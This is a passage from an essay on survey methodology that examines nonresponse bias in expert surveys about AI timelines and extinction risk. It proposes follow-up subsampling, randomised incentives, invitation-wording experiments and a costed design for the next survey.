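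Using a single ratio for everyone is a simplification, since worry might affect replies more in some countries or fields than in others. Metrick and Wang tried two elaborate corrections within demographic cells, and neither did better than the simple one. This is some reason to start with one ratio and add detail only if there is evidence for it.

Weighting by region moves the HLMI date from 2047 to about 2046. If people who expect HLMI soon were also 1.5 times as likely to reply, correcting for that would move the date to about 2049, or to about 2044 if those who expect it late were more likely to reply by the same ratio. These figures are rough because they use the simplified example in which a ratio of 1.5 shifts the date by two and a half years. This five-year range is less than a third of the 17-year gap between the two formats of the HLMI question, which no weighting of respondents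 can remove.

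## Sampling designs that would reduce or measure the bias

Weighting makes the people who replied stand in for those who didn't, so finding out what nonrespondents think requires asking them again and getting answers. It would be unrealistic to do this for all 15,681 people who didn't respond to ESPAI in 2023, but a few hundred would be enough if the organisers picked them at random and persuaded most of them to answer.

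### Following up a random few

The method dates from 1946, when two statisticians at the US Census Bureau wanted to use cheap postal questionnaires without accepting the bias that came with them. Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a reprinted excerpt from their article, advocate sampling twice. The pollster posts questionnaires to a large sample, then draws a random sample of the people who didn't answer and sends interviewers to them. Each group's average counts in proportion to the group's share of everyone asked:

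estimate = share who replied × their average + share who did not × the follow-up average

Suppose AI Impacts had drawn 400 of its 2023 non-respondents at random, offered them $500 each, and persuaded 280. That would have cost $140,000, close to the $138,900 it would take to pay all 2,778 respondents $50. Suppose also that 30% of the 280 were worried, meaning that they gave extremely bad outcomes of HLMI at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% of the original respondents. The estimate for everyone asked is

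0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 30 = 31.2%

which implies that worried researchers were 1.35 times as likely to reply to the original survey. The 280 late answers count for 85% of the result and the thousands of earlier ones for only 15%, so nearly all the chance error comes from the follow-up. Its standard error, the typical size of that chance error, is

0.85 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 280) = 2.3 points

The 95% interval is about 27% to 36%, and the response ratio ranges from 1.1 to 1.7. That would be enough to show that worried researchers were more likely to reply, and just enough to rule out selection as strong as the Digest's.

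These figures depend on the assumption that the 120 people who still refused think like the 280 who replied. Without that assumption, the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 49%, ignoring chance error. That range is about 26 points wide (0.85 × 0.30), compared with 85 points before the follow-up. If the same money had instead bought 2,800 more replies at $50 each, the response rate would have doubled to 30%, but the range would still be 70 points wide. The follow-up narrows the range more because each person in it was chosen at random and represents 39 non-respondents, while a volunteer represents only themselves.

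Hansen and Hurwitz also worked out how to divide a budget between questionnaires and interviews. For ESPAI, their reasoning favours emailing far fewer people. If the organisers emailed a random 1,000 authors, they might get 150 replies for $7,500. They could then draw a random 380 of the 850 who had not replied and persuade 266 of them to respond for $133,000. The standard error would be about 2.5 points, nearly as low as before, for half the total cost. But they would lose the large number of respondents that AI Impacts needs for its many randomly assigned question versions.

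Government statisticians use this method routinely. According to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, the Census Bureau first contacts households by post and telephone for its American Community Survey, then selects a subsample of those that haven't answered. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel recommend the method in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* for surveys of small businesses, which in effect opt in. They argue that staff should follow up only a random subsample, because otherwise it is debatable whether the respondents are still a random sample. AI Impacts sent at least four reminders to everyone, which raised the response rate but left each recipient to decide whether to be included.

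### Would 70% agree?

The weak point of the example is the 280 acceptances. Cahalan got 80% of his Cedar Rapids sample to take part by telephone, but people were easier to reach in the 1930s. The one follow-up of this kind in a survey about the future of AI got only three replies from 28 people. After their survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom picked these 28 non-respondents at random from two of their four groups and emailed them personally to press for an answer, explaining that it would help to measure bias.

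Two of the three who replied were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, and on average those two expected HLMI decades earlier than the members of that group who had replied at once. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that sceptics were not responding, but warned that the sample was too small for confidence. Because 25 of the 28 still did not reply, the result provides almost no evidence either way.

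The table shows how the $500 follow-up of 400 people would change if fewer of them accepted. The bottom row uses Müller and Bostrom's response rate.

| Share who accept | Answers | Cost | Standard error (points) | Width of range with no assumptions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 280 | $140,000 | 2.3 | 26 |
| 50% | 200 | $100,000 | 2.8 | 43 |
| 30% | 120 | $60,000 | 3.6 | 60 |
| 11% | 43 | $21,500 | 5.9 | 76 |

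As acceptance falls, the standard error grows slowly but the range grows fast. A follow-up with 30% acceptance would look respectable in a results table and still have most of the original problem. *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents* (Rao, 1986) suggests estimators for surveys in which a "hard core" of people refuse even the follow-up. For ESPAI, the hard core probably includes the strongest critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of Müller and Bostrom's conferences, told them that "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", although their invitation had asked people to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

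Müller and Bostrom offered no money, so offering $500 might get many more responses. A shorter questionnaire might help as much. ESPAI takes a median of 16 minutes, but the organisers could ask the follow-up group only when HLMI will arrive and what its long-run effect will be. Because earlier questions can affect later answers, they would also need to give the short version to some of the original sample.

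Researchers would also have to contact non-respondents within weeks of the survey, because opinions about AI change. Contacting the 2023 non-respondents now would measure the effect of three years of news along with the non-response bias. Cahalan could wait months because he was asking people how they had voted, and past votes don't change.

### Randomising the payment

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it could do more to estimate bias, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. The 2023 pilot came close to such an experiment, since Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. But the paid group replied so much more readily that within four days the researchers decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group.

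They do not publish the two response rates or compare the two groups' answers. A comparison would have directly tested Christiano's argument that money weakens the link between opinion and replying, but it would have reliably detected only large differences. If 150 people had replied in the paid group and 80 in the unpaid group, the difference in the share who were worried would have had a margin of error of about 13 points.

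Grace's remark that $100 "if anything" lowered the response rate is even weaker evidence. She tried it in 2022, the year of her informal tests on small batches of invitations. With 100 people in each batch and a response rate of 9%, chance could easily produce a gap of 7 points. Researchers may also take an unexpected offer of $100 for a scam. In either case, we can't infer from her remark how people would react to a larger sum offered by phone.

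Michael Bailey, a political scientist who studies polling, has argued for routinely randomising incentives to detect selection. The incentive must change whether people reply without changing what they think. If answers then shift as the response rate rises, opinion and willingness to reply are linked, and researchers can use the size of the shift in a statistical model to estimate what the remaining non-respondents think.

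For example, suppose that a small payment gets replies from 10% of researchers, of whom 40% are worried, and a large payment gets replies from 20%, of whom 38% are worried. The extra people whom the large payment brought in are then

(0.20 × 38 − 0.10 × 40) / 0.10 = 36%

worried. What this implies about the 80% who would turn down both payments depends on how money works:

- If the larger payment adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's chance of replying, the extra people are typical of all researchers, and the true share is 36%.
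- If it multiplies everyone's odds of replying by the same factor, the true share is 26%.
- If it multiplies everyone's chance of replying by the same factor, the two payments would attract the same mix of people however strong the selection was, and the experiment would detect nothing.

So the same two numbers give either 36% or 26%, depending on the model. The shift is also hard to measure. Even if the organisers had divided all 18,459 working addresses between the two payments, chance would typically have produced a gap of about 2 points, as large as the one in the example. Randomised payment is therefore more useful as an addition to a follow-up sample than as a replacement for one.

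Payment also motivates some recipients more than others. Grace and colleagues note that respondents in some countries could only donate the reward to charity, and that the payment service refused to pay some people. An analyst would have to examine those countries separately.

### Randomising what the invitation reveals

The organisers could test whether knowing that the survey covers AI risk changes who replies. A random half of the invitations would mention only "the future of AI progress", and the other half would add that the survey covers the risk of human extinction.

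Müller and Bostrom's results show why this is worth testing. Two of their groups had attended conferences that they had organised or hosted, so the members knew who was asking, and 58% replied. In the two groups where most people presumably did not know them, 16% did. The groups that knew them were also far more pessimistic. On average they gave existential catastrophe an 18% and a 24% chance, compared with 6% and 8% in the others. Müller and Bostrom report an average of 18% for all respondents, but averaging the groups by the number of people invited gives

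(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) / 549 = 12%

so the uneven response raised the published figure by about half. Recognition may not have caused the uneven response. One of the conferences was for people committed to building general AI, who had other reasons to care about the questionnaire. Random assignment would remove that doubt for ESPAI, because the two halves of the list would hold the same opinions before anyone opened the email.

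The organisers should count worried and unworried repliers separately in each half. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who get the vague invitation, 57 worried and 93 unworried researchers reply, and that naming the risk changes those numbers to 63 and 77. The subject has then attracted some worried people and put off more of the others, and it has multiplied the response ratio by

(63 / 77) / (57 / 93) = 1.33

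If neither count changed, that would mean knowing the subject makes no difference, and recognition of the survey could hardly have biased earlier rounds. If only the worried count rose, that would support the suspicion that concerned people are eager to take part. If only the unworried count fell, that would mean Dietterich's reaction is common.

The experiment cannot measure the ratio under the vague invitation, but it limits how much of that ratio could come from people recognising the survey. If a fifth of the people who got the vague email recognised the survey and reacted as strongly as the informed half, recognition would account for a ratio of only about 1.06. The result would be inconclusive with 1,000 invitations of each kind, but with 5,000 of each, the 95% interval around 1.33 would run from about 1.1 to 1.65.

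Hiding the subject also lets the organisers count some of the people who dislike it, because they will start the questionnaire and then leave. If the invitation named the subject, recipients who object to it would never start, so they would not be counted. The invitation for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* revealed only that the survey was related to AI, and 86% of the researchers who started it finished, compared with 95% for ESPAI in 2023. Colleagues talk to each other, so if the organisers tell only half the list the subject, they should send both versions of the invitation at the same time and expect the subject to be harder to hide in the next round.

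### Comparing early and late replies

People who answer only after several reminders are presumably more like non-respondents than people who answer within the hour are. If early respondents are more worried than late ones, non-respondents are probably less worried still, and the published figures are probably too high. The opposite trend would suggest they are too low. If there is no trend, reluctance to answer is probably unrelated to worry, at least among people who eventually answer after a reminder.

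AI Impacts could compare early and late replies using answers it already has. In 2022, about half of the replies came before any reminders, so the early and late groups were roughly equal in size. Comparing two equal groups from the 2023 survey would reveal a difference of about 4 points or more. Grace and colleagues report no such comparison.

Late repliers are an imperfect stand-in for people who never reply, because they did eventually answer. Someone who puts off a survey because of a deadline is a good stand-in for people who are too busy to take it, but a poor one for people who refuse on principle. Response speed also varies with time zone and working hours, so the analyst should compare early and late repliers within regions.

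### What a panel gains and loses

A recruited panel such as LEAP gets more thought from each person and can track how their views change, but it can also lose members. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists expert dropout as a traditional limitation of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

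Selection enters a panel when people decide whether to join and again at every round. LEAP lost most of the people on its lists at the first step, and nearly a quarter of its respondents by the second survey. Response ratios at successive steps multiply. If worried people were 1.3 times as likely to join, and then 2% more likely than others to stay each month, the ratio after a year would be

1.3 × 1.02¹² = 1.65

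Such a small monthly difference would not be noticeable from one survey to the next, but within a year it would bring the panel close to the Digest's ratio.

A panel, unlike ESPAI, has earlier answers from people who drop out. Its organisers can check whether those people were less worried than the ones who stayed, and correct for any difference. Dropout is therefore easier to handle than people never joining, because the organisers have no earlier answers from those people. LEAP still has this second problem, although it pays its 339 experts $2,000 a year each, or $678,000 in total before prizes.

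Organisers could build a better panel from the follow-up sample by inviting the 280 persuaded non-respondents and a matching random sample of the original respondents to answer again each year. They would already have measured the initial selection into this panel.

### Who is on the list

Following up with non-respondents doesn't correct the bias from leaving people out of the survey's sampling frame. ESPAI's frame leaves out the main AI ethics conferences, as Mitchell complained, and staff at AI companies who don't publish.

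The sampling frame can matter more than the response rate. Müller and Bostrom got their highest response rate, 65%, from participants in the conference on general AI, who rated existential catastrophe four times as probable as members of the Greek AI association did. Even an excellent response rate from that conference would be a bad guide to the opinions of AI researchers as a whole.

Company staff who don't publish may hold different views from academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading AI companies about whether AI could set off explosive growth by automating its own development. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems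 for internal use. If that happens, company staff will be judging systems that other researchers have never seen, and the gap in opinion could widen.

Interviews with 25 chosen people cannot show how large the gap is, and ESPAI's industry respondents gave the same median for extinction as its academics. Including unpublished company staff could also have only a modest effect on the totals. If they were a fifth of the wider field and 45% of them were worried, compared with 31% of authors, the overall share would rise by less than 3 points. Including researchers in AI ethics might lower the share if many of them regard extinction as a distraction from present harms.

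Nobody has a complete list of researchers at AI companies, but survey organisers could build a partial one from technical report credits and professional profiles, and sample from it at random. They should publish these results separately, because adding new groups to the main estimate would change its target population and make it hard to compare with earlier rounds.

The existing frame is also becoming too large to invite in full. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 2,445 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and nearly 19,800 in 2025, which is growth of about 30% a year. If the number of authors at ESPAI's venues has grown at that rate since 2022, paying 15% of them $50 each would now cost about $300,000. A random sample of 10,000 authors would be almost as precise at a quarter of the cost.

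### A design for the next survey

The next survey could start with 10,000 authors drawn at random from the same six venues, with $50 for each reply. A 15% response rate would produce 1,500 replies and cost $75,000. The table lists additions to this design, most valuable first. Costs cover only payments to respondents, not staff time for tracing and telephoning people.

| Addition | Extra cost | What it would reveal |
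|---|---|---|
| Pursue 400 random non-respondents within a month, at $500 each | $140,000 if 70% accept | The response ratio, to within about 25% either way |
| Name AI risk in half of the invitations | None | How strongly knowledge of the subject attracts or repels people |
| Compare early and late replies | None | The likely direction of the bias |
| Pursue 200 unpublished company staff and 200 ethics authors in the same way | $140,000 if 70% accept | Coverage error, to within about 8 points for each group |
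| Pay $100 instead of $50 to a random half | About $40,000 | A weak check on the follow-up's result |
| Turn the follow-up group into a yearly panel | Up to $140,000 a year | Changes of opinion, free of changes in who replies |

The 400 people should come from the half that got the vague invitation, since earlier rounds used that version. The organisers should also publish their analysis plan before sending anything, as AI Impacts did in 2023, and include how they will account for people who refuse twice.

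The base survey and the top three additions would cost $215,000 in total, less than the estimated cost of paying respondents from the full list. With a budget of only $140,000, it would be better to email a smaller sample of 1,000 authors and spend nearly all the money on reaching those who don't answer.
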